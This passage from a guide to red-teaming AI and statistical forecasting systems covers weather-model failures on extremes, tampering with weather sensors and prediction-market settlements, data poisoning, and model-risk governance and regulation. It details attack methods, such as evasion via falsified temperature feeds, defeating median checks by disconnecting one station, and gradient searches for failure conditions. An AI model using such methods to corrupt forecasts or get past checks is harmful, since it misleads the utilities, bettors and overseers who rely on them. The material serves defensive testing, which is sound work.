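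Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. Forecasters relying on them would have warned people in the right place, but of a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

Some knowledge carried over between regions. Models trained without one basin's strong storms could still forecast very intense storms there, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. In the western Pacific, they forecast 3 of 13 storms as well as the model trained on all the data. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, probably because those systems form differently. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, which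 fits this pattern.

### Later evidence on extremes

The failure also occurs in AI models other than FourCastNet and in weather other than cyclones. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on weather that broke the local record for the time of year. They counted 162,751 heat records across the grid in 2020 alone, although a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than the AI models at nearly all lead times, even though most of the AI models were better on ordinary days. The further the weather exceeded the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it, as if their forecasts were capped.

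Newer AI models have improved, but unevenly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared three AI ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. The best AI model, FGN, gave better probabilities of a storm's location for about 90% of the 2025 storms they could score, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak.

This fits what Sun and colleagues found. Storms mostly follow large-scale winds, which are not rare, so a model can learn to forecast paths without seeing many extreme storms. But AI models can also fail on unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone paths overall but not on rare sudden turns.

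The models may forecast winds that are too weak partly because of their training data. The reanalysis used to train them underestimates the strongest winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues found signs of its influence even after further training on better data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a database of past cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of intensity, path and size were as good as forecasts that leading operational models made a day or more later. These results don't contradict the experiment of Sun and colleagues, because the newer models had strong storms in their training data. Nobody has shown that they could forecast a storm stronger than any in that data.

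A utility could run the same kind of experiment on its demand forecaster. It would remove the coldest days from the training data, train the model several times and test it on those days. It would also train control models on data with the same number of randomly chosen milder days removed instead. If only the models trained without the coldest days fail, the utility has reason to distrust its forecaster in the next record cold spell. Demand models are usually small enough that training them repeatedly takes little compute.

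### Starting from the loss

Reverse stress testing starts from an unacceptable loss and works backwards to the conditions that could cause it, whereas an ordinary stress test picks a scenario and calculates the loss. The method comes from finance. According to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026), the usual approach there is to look for the most likely conditions that would produce an extreme loss.

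The utility in our example might decide that its forecast must never be 5% too low on a cold evening. On a peak of 1,000 megawatts, that is a shortfall of 50 megawatts. Suppose the shortfall is

12 × *t* + 16 × *w*

where *t* shows how much too warm the temperature forecast is and *w* how much the wind exceeds its forecast, since wind draws heat out of houses. Both are in standard deviations, so a value of 1 is an ordinary error. If the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the most likely way to reach 50 is the one with the smallest *t*² + *w*²:

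| Cause of a 50-megawatt shortfall | *t* | *w* | Likelihood compared with the joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 4.2 | 0 | 1/260 |
| Wind alone | 0 | 3.1 | 1/6 |
| Both together | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1 |

A red team that tested each error separately, up to 3 standard deviations, would find shortfalls of only 36 and 48 megawatts and pass the system, even though two fairly ordinary errors together would break the utility's rule.

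For a real model, the team can search with the gradient methods that attackers use, but penalise unlikely conditions instead of setting a perturbation budget. Because the shortfall is the gap between actual demand and the forecast, the team also needs a source other than the forecaster for what demand would be under the conditions it searches. It could use a simulation of how buildings lose heat, or records from a region that has already had such weather.

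### Keeping scenarios plausible

A search that ignores plausibility will find disasters that could never happen, such as a heatwave in a snowstorm. The central difficulty in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) is finding scenarios that are both severe and plausible. The paper derives them from a statistical model of rare events instead of picking them by hand.

A scenario needs to be plausible as a whole, not just in each part. *Analytical scores for stress scenarios* (2020) points out that people usually choose the size of each shock separately, which gives little indication of how likely the combination is, and suggests scoring the whole scenario with a joint distribution. In the utility's case, a 50-megawatt shortfall would occur on about one cold evening in 160 if the forecast errors were independent. If an early cold front tends to spoil both forecasts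 at once, giving their errors a correlation of 0.5, the shortfall would occur on about one cold evening in 50.

The utility fitted the statistical model behind these figures mostly to ordinary days, and the relationship between errors may change in extreme weather. The team can check this by leaving a severe past cold spell out of the data and scoring it as if it were an invented scenario. If the model rates the real cold spell as practically impossible, it would also rule out invented scenarios that the team ought to test.

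Physical simulation can produce scenarios beyond the historical record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradients to find small changes in the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With these changes, the simulated storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They found similar scenarios for four other hurricanes. A red team should rerun such a storm in a different, physics-based model to check that it does not depend on one model's errors.

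The choice of test cases can also favour a bad forecaster. If the team tests only evenings when demand reached a record, a model that forecasts a record every evening will look excellent. Zhang and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They dealt with it by also testing the occasions when a model forecast a record, whether or not one followed. The utility's red team should likewise include cold evenings when demand stayed normal, and count the unneeded power the utility would have bought.

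## Tampering with the recorded outcome

Operators score a forecasting system by comparing its forecasts with a record of what happened, and they use the same record to train the next version. Betting markets and insurers use it to decide who gets paid. Someone who falsifies the record can therefore distort the scores, the training and the payouts without touching the model or its inputs.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.99 probability that a city's highest temperature today will be 18 degrees. If the record shows 18, the squared error is 0.0001. If a false reading changes the record to 22:

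- The squared error is 0.98, so a good forecast counts as a terrible one.
- The next model learns that today's weather pattern led to 22 degrees.
- A trader who relied on the forecast loses the bet, and whoever bet on 22 wins at long odds.

### The Paris sensor

Someone may have tampered with the recorded outcome of bets on the weather in Paris in April 2026. The prediction market Polymarket settled bets on the city's daily high using a single station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the national weather service, Météo-France. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the temperature there reached 18.8 degrees in the late afternoon of 15 April and began to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9 in twelve minutes. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse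 and Baudier Kim) describes a similar jump to 22 degrees at about 7 p.m. on 6 April, after an afternoon that averaged 18.

NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader bet $119 against a high of 18 degrees on 15 April and made $21,398. The price implied that the bet had about a 1 in 180 chance of winning. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* adds that an account less than a month old won nearly $14,000 with a $735 bet on 6 April. Traders bet about $1.4 million on the two days' contracts, with more than twice the usual amount on each.

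No neighbouring station recorded the jumps. Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system, citing "physical findings" on one instrument and its analysis of the data. The police confirmed that their cybercrime division was investigating. Together, these facts are strong evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor. The bets are weaker evidence about who did it, because some people bet on unlikely outcomes every day, and a few of them will win large sums whenever a surprise happens.

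Nobody has publicly confirmed the method of the alleged tampering. The popular story that someone used a hairdryer began as a guess on internet forums. The picture of a man pointing one at a weather station was AI-generated, according to Irish Examiner's *French police probe alleged tampering with weather sensor to win bets*. The guess is physically plausible. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the odd readings, told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees.

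The investigators do not appear to have announced any conclusion since. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July. The order does not establish what happened to the sensor. The company was contesting its ban in August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

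Polymarket let the payouts stand and on 19 April switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget airport. The bets still depended on a single station. Hallali noticed the tampering quickly because his firm certifies weather data for parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement crosses a set level. The same false reading could therefore also have triggered insurance payments.

Bettors may also try to influence a person whose work determines the recorded outcome. Bettors threatened an Israeli journalist who had reported a missile hit near Jerusalem, because nearly $1 million depended on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Others discussed contacting the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank whose maps settle dozens of bets on the front line in Ukraine. Language-model forecasters answer questions of this kind, and a red team can't check the outcomes with a measuring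 instrument.

### Moving a price at the last second

Whoever heated the Paris sensor, if anyone did, made it report a temperature that the surrounding air did not have. A trader who bets on a price can change the price itself. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute period at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. An invented example shows the incentive:

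- A trader buys 20,000 contracts at $0.40 each, for $8,000.
- With seconds left, Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price. The trader buys enough Bitcoin to push it above, and loses $3,000 when the price falls back.
- The contracts pay $20,000, so the trader gains $9,000.

After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange, was about 50% higher in the last ten seconds before each close than it had been before any such contract existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the outcome was still close to a coin toss, which is when a push is most likely to change it. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price move also reversed within ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news would have lasted.

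Dai and colleagues then labelled as manipulated the tenth of contracts with the largest late imbalance relative to earlier trading in the same five minutes. The cut-off is a convention, so it does not tell us how common manipulation was. In these contracts, a push towards the less likely side, the underdog, often changed the result:

| Chance the market gave the favourite | Underdog wins normally | Underdog wins after a large push in its favour |
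|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

The table probably overstates the effect of manipulation. A burst of buying raises the price whatever the buyer's motive, so genuine late news would also help the underdog. The price's quick reversal is better evidence of manipulation.

The profit figures also call for caution. Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among about 243,000 accounts. These accounts made $8.2 million on the labelled contracts and roughly broke even on the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million on the labelled ones. But an account counted as a manipulator only if it had made at least $2,000 on the labelled contracts, so a high profit there was partly guaranteed. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred manipulation from profits and did not observe anyone's intent.

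They also consider an innocent explanation, that a firm that had sold many "up" contracts might buy Bitcoin to limit its losses if the price rose. They reply that a contract priced above 90% hardly responds to Bitcoin's price, so there is little risk to offset. That is true near 100% but less so near 90%, where a standard model with normally distributed price changes still gives the contract 44% of the sensitivity it has at 50%. They argue more convincingly that a firm limiting its risk would buy gradually as it sold contracts, whereas this buying came in one burst at the end.

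### Google Flu's red and blue teams

The idea that people will manipulate data once it matters is older than these markets. Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, and in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the official figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) used "red team" for people who manipulate the data a forecaster depends on for their own gain. Unlike testers, these people want the error to go unnoticed. The paper's example was campaigns and companies that try to make a candidate or product trend on Twitter because journalists are watching.

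Lazer and colleagues thought Google Flu's errors were more likely caused by Google's own changes to its search engine than by deliberate manipulation, and they did not accuse anyone of it. They called such changes by a data provider "blue team" dynamics (the blue team is the defenders in a red-team exercise). They also warned that the better we get at measuring people's behaviour the way Google Flu did, the more tempting it becomes to distort the measurements.

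The official figures exposed Google's error because they came from doctors, not searches. An operator who uses the same source for both input and outcome loses this protection. If a faulty thermometer reads 4 degrees too high for a month, a model that uses its daily readings will learn to forecast 4 degrees too high and will score well against the same thermometer.

Switching data providers can also affect the outcome record. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that since 14 August 2026 the prediction market Kalshi has settled bets on New York's daily high temperature with data from The Weather Company instead of the National Weather Service. If the two sources differ by half a degree, a forecaster trained on the old one may seem to get worse even though neither the model nor the weather has changed. The Weather Company also has some interest in the betting, because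 it can earn a fee when its readers open Kalshi accounts. Tampering with a sensor doesn't require inside information, so it remains a risk even if weather markets are, as Gil describes them, much less vulnerable to insider trading than others.

### One station or three

A red team can replay the Paris case on a copy of an operator's outcome data. It picks 50 past days, adds a 5-degree jump lasting twelve minutes to one station's evening readings, and counts how many recorded highs change. It then repeats the test with the median of three stations, which is the middle value. These invented daily highs show what to expect:

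| Case | Station A | Station B | Station C | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 18.2 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| A false | 22.0 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| A and B false | 22.0 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| A false, C offline | 22.0 | 18.0 | – | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The median ignores one false reading, however large, but fails if the attacker controls two stations. It also fails if one station is offline, because the median of two readings is their average. An attacker might therefore disconnect one station, which is easier than falsifying its temperature, and heat another.

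Even with all three stations working, one false reading can move the median a little. If the attacker heats station C instead of A, the readings are 18.2, 18.0 and 22.0, and the median rises from 18.0 to 18.2. A bet on whether the high exceeds 18.1 would then pay the wrong side. The red team should therefore test days when the true value was close to a threshold.

The three sources also have to be independent. Three websites that republish the same airport reading count as only one source. The Bitcoin contract had a less obvious version of this problem. It settled on a price that combined many exchanges, using medians at two stages, yet Dai and colleagues found that pushing the price on one exchange could still decide the outcome. Unlike separate thermometers, exchanges affect each other, because traders buy Bitcoin where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive. A push on Binance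 therefore soon moves the price on the other exchanges too.

Taking the median of several stations can discard a true reading, because a thunderstorm can cool one airport and miss the next. For a forecast of conditions on a particular runway, a second sensor at the same airport would be a better check than a station in another town.

### A short window or a long one

A brief false reading has the most influence when the outcome depends on a single moment. A daily high is the day's highest reading, so twelve minutes were enough to change it in Paris. If the sensor had read 5 degrees too high for half an hour, the day's average would have risen by only about 0.1 degrees.

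Polymarket changed its Bitcoin contracts in this way. Since 14 August 2026, the five-minute contract has settled on the average price over the last 60 seconds instead of a single price. Suppose Bitcoin started the period at $100,000 and stands at $99,970 until a trader pushes it up by $60 for the last ten seconds:

- The final price is $100,030, so under the old rule "up" wins.
- The average is (50 × 99,970 + 10 × 100,030) / 60 = $99,980, so under the new rule "down" wins.

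Under the new rule, the trader would have to raise the price by at least $180 instead of $30 to win with a push in the last ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before Polymarket first introduced averaging on 7 August with the 79 days from 14 August. The late imbalance fell from 30% to 13% above its original level, and the price no longer moved unusually at the close. When the favourite had at least a 90% chance, the underdog won after a large push in its favour 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% of the time afterwards, which is about as often as it won without a push. Part of that drop occurred because averaging weakens the effect of every late price move, manipulative or not. But large pushes also became rarer and were no longer concentrated in close contests, which suggests that traders had less reason to make them.

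The accounts that had made $7.4 million on the labelled contracts before the new rule made only $8,000 on them afterwards. This drop exaggerates the rule's effect, because a group chosen for its past winnings includes lucky traders who would probably have done worse anyway.

A longer betting period also helps, because it gives the price time to move too far from its starting point for a manipulator to push it back. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract raised the late imbalance by 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. The longer period may not explain all of this difference. If prices move randomly, tripling the period makes the typical move √3, or about 1.7, times as large, so the price ends within a given distance of its starting point only about 40% less often. The fifteen-minute results also come from earlier dates.

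A red team can replay past prices, add pushes of different sizes and count how many outcomes change under each settlement rule. It should also test pushes spread over the whole minute. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted this way, but their data cover only the first 79 days of the new rule.

### When a false reading enters retraining

Someone who tampers with a sensor to win a bet may not be targeting a forecasting model, but the false reading can still end up in a model's training data. Unlike a planted backdoor, the false reading needs no trigger to do harm. Suppose a weather service corrects each forecast by the average of its last ten errors. One reading that is 4 degrees too high makes the next ten forecasts 0.4 degrees too warm. A correction based on the median error would barely change.

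To test a larger model, the red team can train one copy on the clean record and another on a record with a few false highs, then compare their forecasts for days in neither training set. It should repeat the training several times, because two neural networks trained on identical data can produce different forecasts. The team can then correct the false highs in the original source and check whether the corrections reach the training archive. An archive that downloads each day's readings once and never updates them will keep the errors.

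A contract's outcome may stand even after the reading behind it is corrected. If Météo-France concludes that the true high on 15 April was 18.8 degrees, the Polymarket contract will still have settled on the higher reading. An operator should store the original reading, the corrected reading and the contract's outcome separately. A model meant to forecast the weather should train on the corrected reading. A trading model has to predict what the contract will pay, but if it trains on manipulated outcomes, it may learn to make the same bets as the manipulators.

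Operators also need a rule for excluding suspicious outcomes from the score. If they investigate only outcomes to which their forecaster gave a low probability, they will mostly remove its mistakes and make it look better than it is. The person who decides whether a reading is valid should compare it with readings from other stations, without seeing the forecast.

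## From findings to model governance

Model governance is the set of rules and responsibilities for deciding how serious a weakness found by a red team is, what to do about it and whether the remedy works. To show this process from start to finish, the example below uses hypothetical results from the trader scenario, tested by the red team at the utility from the earlier examples.

### Writing up the finding

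The utility's demand model takes its temperatures from a single weather service. The red team's record should let somebody who missed the exercise repeat it:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The trader can raise 12 of 48 hourly temperatures by up to 2 degrees, but cannot query the model or enter the utility's computers |
| Test | 50 winter days that the team did not use to develop the attack |
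| Attack | The evening-peak forecast falls by at least 30 megawatts (3%) on 20 days |
| Placebo | Changes of the same size in random directions do this on 2 days |
| Clean re-run | No change |
| Existing checks | The range check accepts the false temperatures on all 50 days |
| Decision | On the 20 days, the utility buys an average of 34 megawatts too little for each of three peak hours |

The attack succeeded on 18 more days than the placebo, or 36% of the total. If the two runs count as independent samples, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so the low end of the range is just above the 20% threshold the team had set.

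The weather service belongs to another company, so the team had no right to break into it and altered a copy of the feed instead. The record should list the trader's access as an assumption, because the exercise shows what false temperatures would do but not how easily somebody could plant them.

A standard vocabulary makes it easier to compare this finding with others. Mahendran and colleagues point to a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, by the type of data, and by whether the attack happens during training or use. The trader's attack is called "evasion" because he feeds false inputs to a trained model.

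The last entry in the record matters most to the people who buy the power. The shortfall is 34 × 3 = 102 megawatt-hours an evening. On 17 of the 20 days, power cost $30 a megawatt-hour more on the day than in advance, so each attack would have cost the utility $3,060, or about $52,000 in total. On the other three days, the region had almost no power to spare and the price reached $1,000 a megawatt-hour. Each of those evenings would have cost the utility $96,900, and it might have had to cut off customers.

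### Rating its severity

Companies often rate a risk by multiplying its likelihood by the damage it would do. That works poorly here, because nobody knows how often traders falsify weather feeds and any probability would be a guess. The red team does know what the attacker needs and what the worst plausible result is, so it can rate those:

| Worst plausible result | Attacker needs several sources or a break-in at the utility | Attacker needs one outside source |
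|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | Low | Medium |
| Customers may lose power | Medium | High |

The finding rates as high because of the three evenings when power was scarce. An average over all 50 days would have hidden them.

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, uses a similar principle in a framework for its examiners. The agency suggests classifying an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much authority people have given it and how closely they oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the utility's finding would rate lower if the forecast only appeared in a weekly newsletter, and higher if software bought the power without human review.

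The cost of a repair should not affect a finding's rating. If a finding drops from "high" to "medium" because the repair is expensive, managers will never see that they are choosing between paying for it and accepting a high risk.

### Choosing a response

The utility has five options:

| Response | What it means here | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the model | Retrain it to react less to small temperature changes | Less accurate forecasts every day |
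| Secure the data | Compare the feed with a second weather service | Takes six weeks to install |
| Limit the use | Buy 30 megawatts more than the forecast on cold evenings | About $900 an evening |
| Add a human check | The forecaster on duty reviews the temperatures | Catches few small changes |
| Accept the risk | Change nothing | The utility bears any loss |

If nobody attacks, the utility loses about $900 an evening, because it buys an extra 90 megawatt-hours at $50 each and resells them at perhaps $40. Over 60 cold evenings that comes to $54,000, which is slightly more than attacks on all 17 ordinary days would cost, but much less than one attack on each of the three worst evenings.

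In the red team's test, the human check misses most of the altered feeds, though it is tempting because it is inexpensive and sounds responsible. The red team shows the forecaster on duty 20 altered feeds mixed with 20 clean ones, and she flags six of the altered feeds and three of the clean ones. This is hardly her fault, since a temperature that is 2 degrees too high looks like an ordinary forecast error.

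The utility decides to buy the extra power now, until it has installed the second weather service. It does not change the model. The National Academies also regard restricting an attacker's access as the first defence, ahead of changes to the AI itself. Before signing a contract, the utility has to check that the second service does not resell the same forecast as the first.

Accepting a risk can also be reasonable if a named manager signs the decision and it expires on a set date. Without an expiry date, a finding can stay open for years after everyone who understood it has left.

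### Retesting against an attacker who adapts

The utility's first version of the new check discards both temperature forecasts when they differ by more than 1 degree and uses yesterday's temperatures instead. The original attack now fails on all 50 days. That is weak evidence for the check, because the engineers designed it to stop exactly this attack. When Lu and Zhang adapted their false articles to get past a list of approved publishers, the list lost most of its benefit as a defence.

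The red team therefore assumes that the trader knows the rule. On an evening when a cold front is due, he sends absurd temperatures so that the check rejects them and the model forecasts demand from yesterday's milder weather. The repair removed the original weakness but made this new attack possible, and it works on 7 of 50 new test days.

In the second version, the system uses the colder of the two temperature forecasts whenever they disagree. The trader's best remaining attack is to raise temperatures by just under 1 degree. In a further 50-day test, this lowers the system's forecast by 16 megawatts on average, and by the full 30 megawatts on two days. With two successes in 50 days, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, which is below one day in five. The red team confirms that the finding can be closed, not the engineers who built the check, and the head of risk accepts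 the remaining risk.

Under the new rule, someone can also make the utility buy too much power by lowering one service's temperatures. The team records this as a separate finding and rates it lower because it wastes money but leaves nobody without electricity.

### The monitoring trigger and the inventory

A repair can stop working when a supplier changes its product or someone switches off a check. The utility needs a signal for when to recheck it, and average forecast error is a poor one because a few bad evenings barely change it.

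Suppose the two weather services normally disagree by more than 1 degree on one evening in 20. The utility could investigate whenever this happens at least twice in a calendar week. The chance of that in an ordinary week is 1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶, or about 4%, so the utility should expect roughly two false alarms a year. It will get more if disagreements cluster in unsettled weather.

This trigger misses a trader who stays just under 1 degree, but he always has to push winter temperatures up. If neither service tends to be warmer, there is only about a 1% chance that the main one will be warmer on at least nine out of ten evenings. A long run in one direction is therefore worth checking.

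The utility should also test whether the alarm goes off when the model fails. The National Academies recommend this for backdoors because nobody can test a model against every possible trigger. Testers simulate an attack that makes the model fail and check whether the monitor detects the failure. The utility can do the same by feeding false temperatures into a copy of the system.

The finding ends up in the model inventory, a list of the organisation's models and what people need to know before relying on them:

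| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Day-ahead power purchases; not decisions to cut off customers |
| Owner | Head of forecasting |
| Data | Two weather services, metered demand |
| Known weakness | Temperatures up to 1 degree too high can pass the check |
| Alarm | Two large disagreements in a week, or a long run of warmer readings |
| Fallback | Demand on similar past days |
| Next test | In a year, or when the model, a weather service or the purchasing rule changes |

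An inventory also shows which other models share the weakness. If the utility's solar and gas forecasts use the same weather service as the tested model, false temperatures could distort all three forecasts at once. Separate reports that rate each model on its own would leave out the combined loss.

### Who can stop the model

The forecaster on duty must not need anyone's permission to stop the utility from buying on the model's forecast. Purchases have a deadline, and the senior manager who could give permission may be asleep. Restarting the model is less urgent, so that decision can wait for the head of risk. Neither the model's developers nor the trading desk should be able to overrule the forecaster, because both have reasons to keep the model running.

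According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the examiners' framework, a person who supervises a running system needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The practical ability is easier to neglect. A forecaster who can stop the model but has no other forecast to use will hesitate to stop it. The utility should run on its fallback method for a few days each year, so that staff know how to use it and how much accuracy they lose. The utility also has to tolerate false alarms, because a forecaster who is reprimanded the first time she stops the model needlessly probably won't stop it again.

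### US guidance for banks

Banks have the most developed rules for this kind of work. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance SR 11-7 on 17 April. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It has no force over utilities or weather services, but its main parts fit the invented finding well:

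- **Effective challenge** is critical analysis by objective experts. They need the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get the model changed.
- **Validation** examines whether a model works as expected and where its limits lie, normally before anyone uses it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest limiting its use or watching it more closely.
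- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened, for example through back-tests.
- **Monitoring** continues after approval, because products, data and markets change.
- **The inventory** should hold enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together, including their reliance on common data.

The agencies assess a model's risk by its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, assumptions and data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the output and what the bank uses it for. A bank can simply monitor an immaterial model, but should examine a material one more rigorously. The same principles apply when a bank buys a model and the seller withholds the code or training data. The bank can still compare the model's forecasts with outcomes.

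SR 26-2 does not mention adversarial testing, attacks or red-teaming. The tests it lists include running a model on data from outside its training sample or from a later period, comparing alternative assumptions and assessing the quality of the inputs. A bank could do all of this without asking what a dishonest data supplier might gain. It can ask that question as part of effective challenge, but it has to do so on its own initiative.

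The guidance is also unenforceable. The agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, the old threshold was $1 billion, and the agencies dropped detailed passages on early-warning measures and on checking computer code. They also put less weight on the independence of validators, omitting the earlier discussion of reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. Banks had complained that supervisors applied the old guidance too rigidly, and a shorter text may reduce pointless paperwork. But removing protections for people who deliver bad news is a loss for red-teaming.

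### Forecasters outside the guidance

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a bank's neural network for forecasting electricity prices, but not a language model that searches the news and forecasts the same prices. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their general risk management.

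The footnote does not define generative AI, so the boundary is not entirely clear. GenCast makes its forecasts from random noise, much as image generators make pictures, but its output is a numerical weather forecast. A bank that used GenCast to trade energy could argue that the model is generative AI or that it is not.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since. By June, however, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress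 that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for examiners that applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems SR 26-2 leaves out. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI and does not imply superhuman ability.) The framework has sixteen components, including testing, cybersecurity, performance monitoring and independent challenge. Two of its ideas are particularly relevant to language-model forecasters. Morrison Foerster report that examiners may treat an AI agent's tools as points where it can be attacked, which would include a forecaster's news search. Monitoring may cover rare events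 that could do serious harm as well as average performance.

But the framework guides examiners and sets no requirements for banks. A bank that runs a forecaster like Bridgewater's has to decide whether to test it with false news, and whether a filter's protection is worth losing the genuine articles it would remove. The bank should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the underlying model, since an update can change how much a single report affects the forecast.

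*Model risk management principles for banks*, a 2023 statement from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, defines models to include methods with qualitative inputs or outputs. An AI forecaster that reads news and writes out its reasoning could therefore fall within the definition.

### The EU AI Act and weather forecasting

The European Union's AI Act deals with attacks directly. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, and three of these matter most for forecasters:

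- Data poisoning would cover the false drops that BackTime plants in an archive.
- Model poisoning means corrupting a pre-trained component, such as a foundation model that a utility downloads and adapts.
- Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as the trader's temperatures.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

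Many forecasting systems will stay outside the rules even then. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but a model that only helps a utility decide how much power to buy probably isn't one. Weather forecasting is not on the list. Mahendran and colleagues say the Act does not specifically regulate forecasting because issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. This can't be the whole reason, because the Act regulates other public tasks, such as sorting emergency calls. A system that uses a weather forecast for one of the listed purposes could still be high-risk.

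Mahendran and colleagues recommend that weather services adopt voluntary codes of conduct based on the Act's requirements for cybersecurity and human oversight, monitor their defences continuously, and tell users about them. This is a sensible first step because weather services already share methods and data and could agree on a code long before any new law. A promise of "robust security" alone would change little, so the code would be more useful if members agreed to falsify one satellite's data in a copy of their system, as proposed earlier, and report how far the forecast moved.

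The Act's oversight rules also require that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's output with the tools available. Such tools might highlight the observations that most influenced a storm forecast. Mahendran and colleagues warn that an attacker can change a forecast without changing its explanation, so a reassuring explanation does not show that the data are genuine.

### When organisations resist

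Rules help only if managers let the red team do its work and then act on its findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Most described testing as the last step before release. By then a serious finding means delay and expensive changes, so managers have a reason not to want one.

One red-teaming case involved weather prediction software. The red team got into the system, paused the sensors that fed the AI and generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers first thought the invented disasters might make good publicity. Then they became furious and ordered the attacks to stop, because they wanted the defending team to win. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. In another project, the boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the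 defenders win to avoid trouble later.

The red teams often had little standing. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another organisation's red team consisted of four part-time interns. They could find faults but had little hope of getting a model changed, so they were unlikely to provide what US bank supervisors call effective challenge. The interviews are also evidence against the agencies' decision to put less weight on organisational structure, because a rigorous test achieves little if the tester's boss can stop it.

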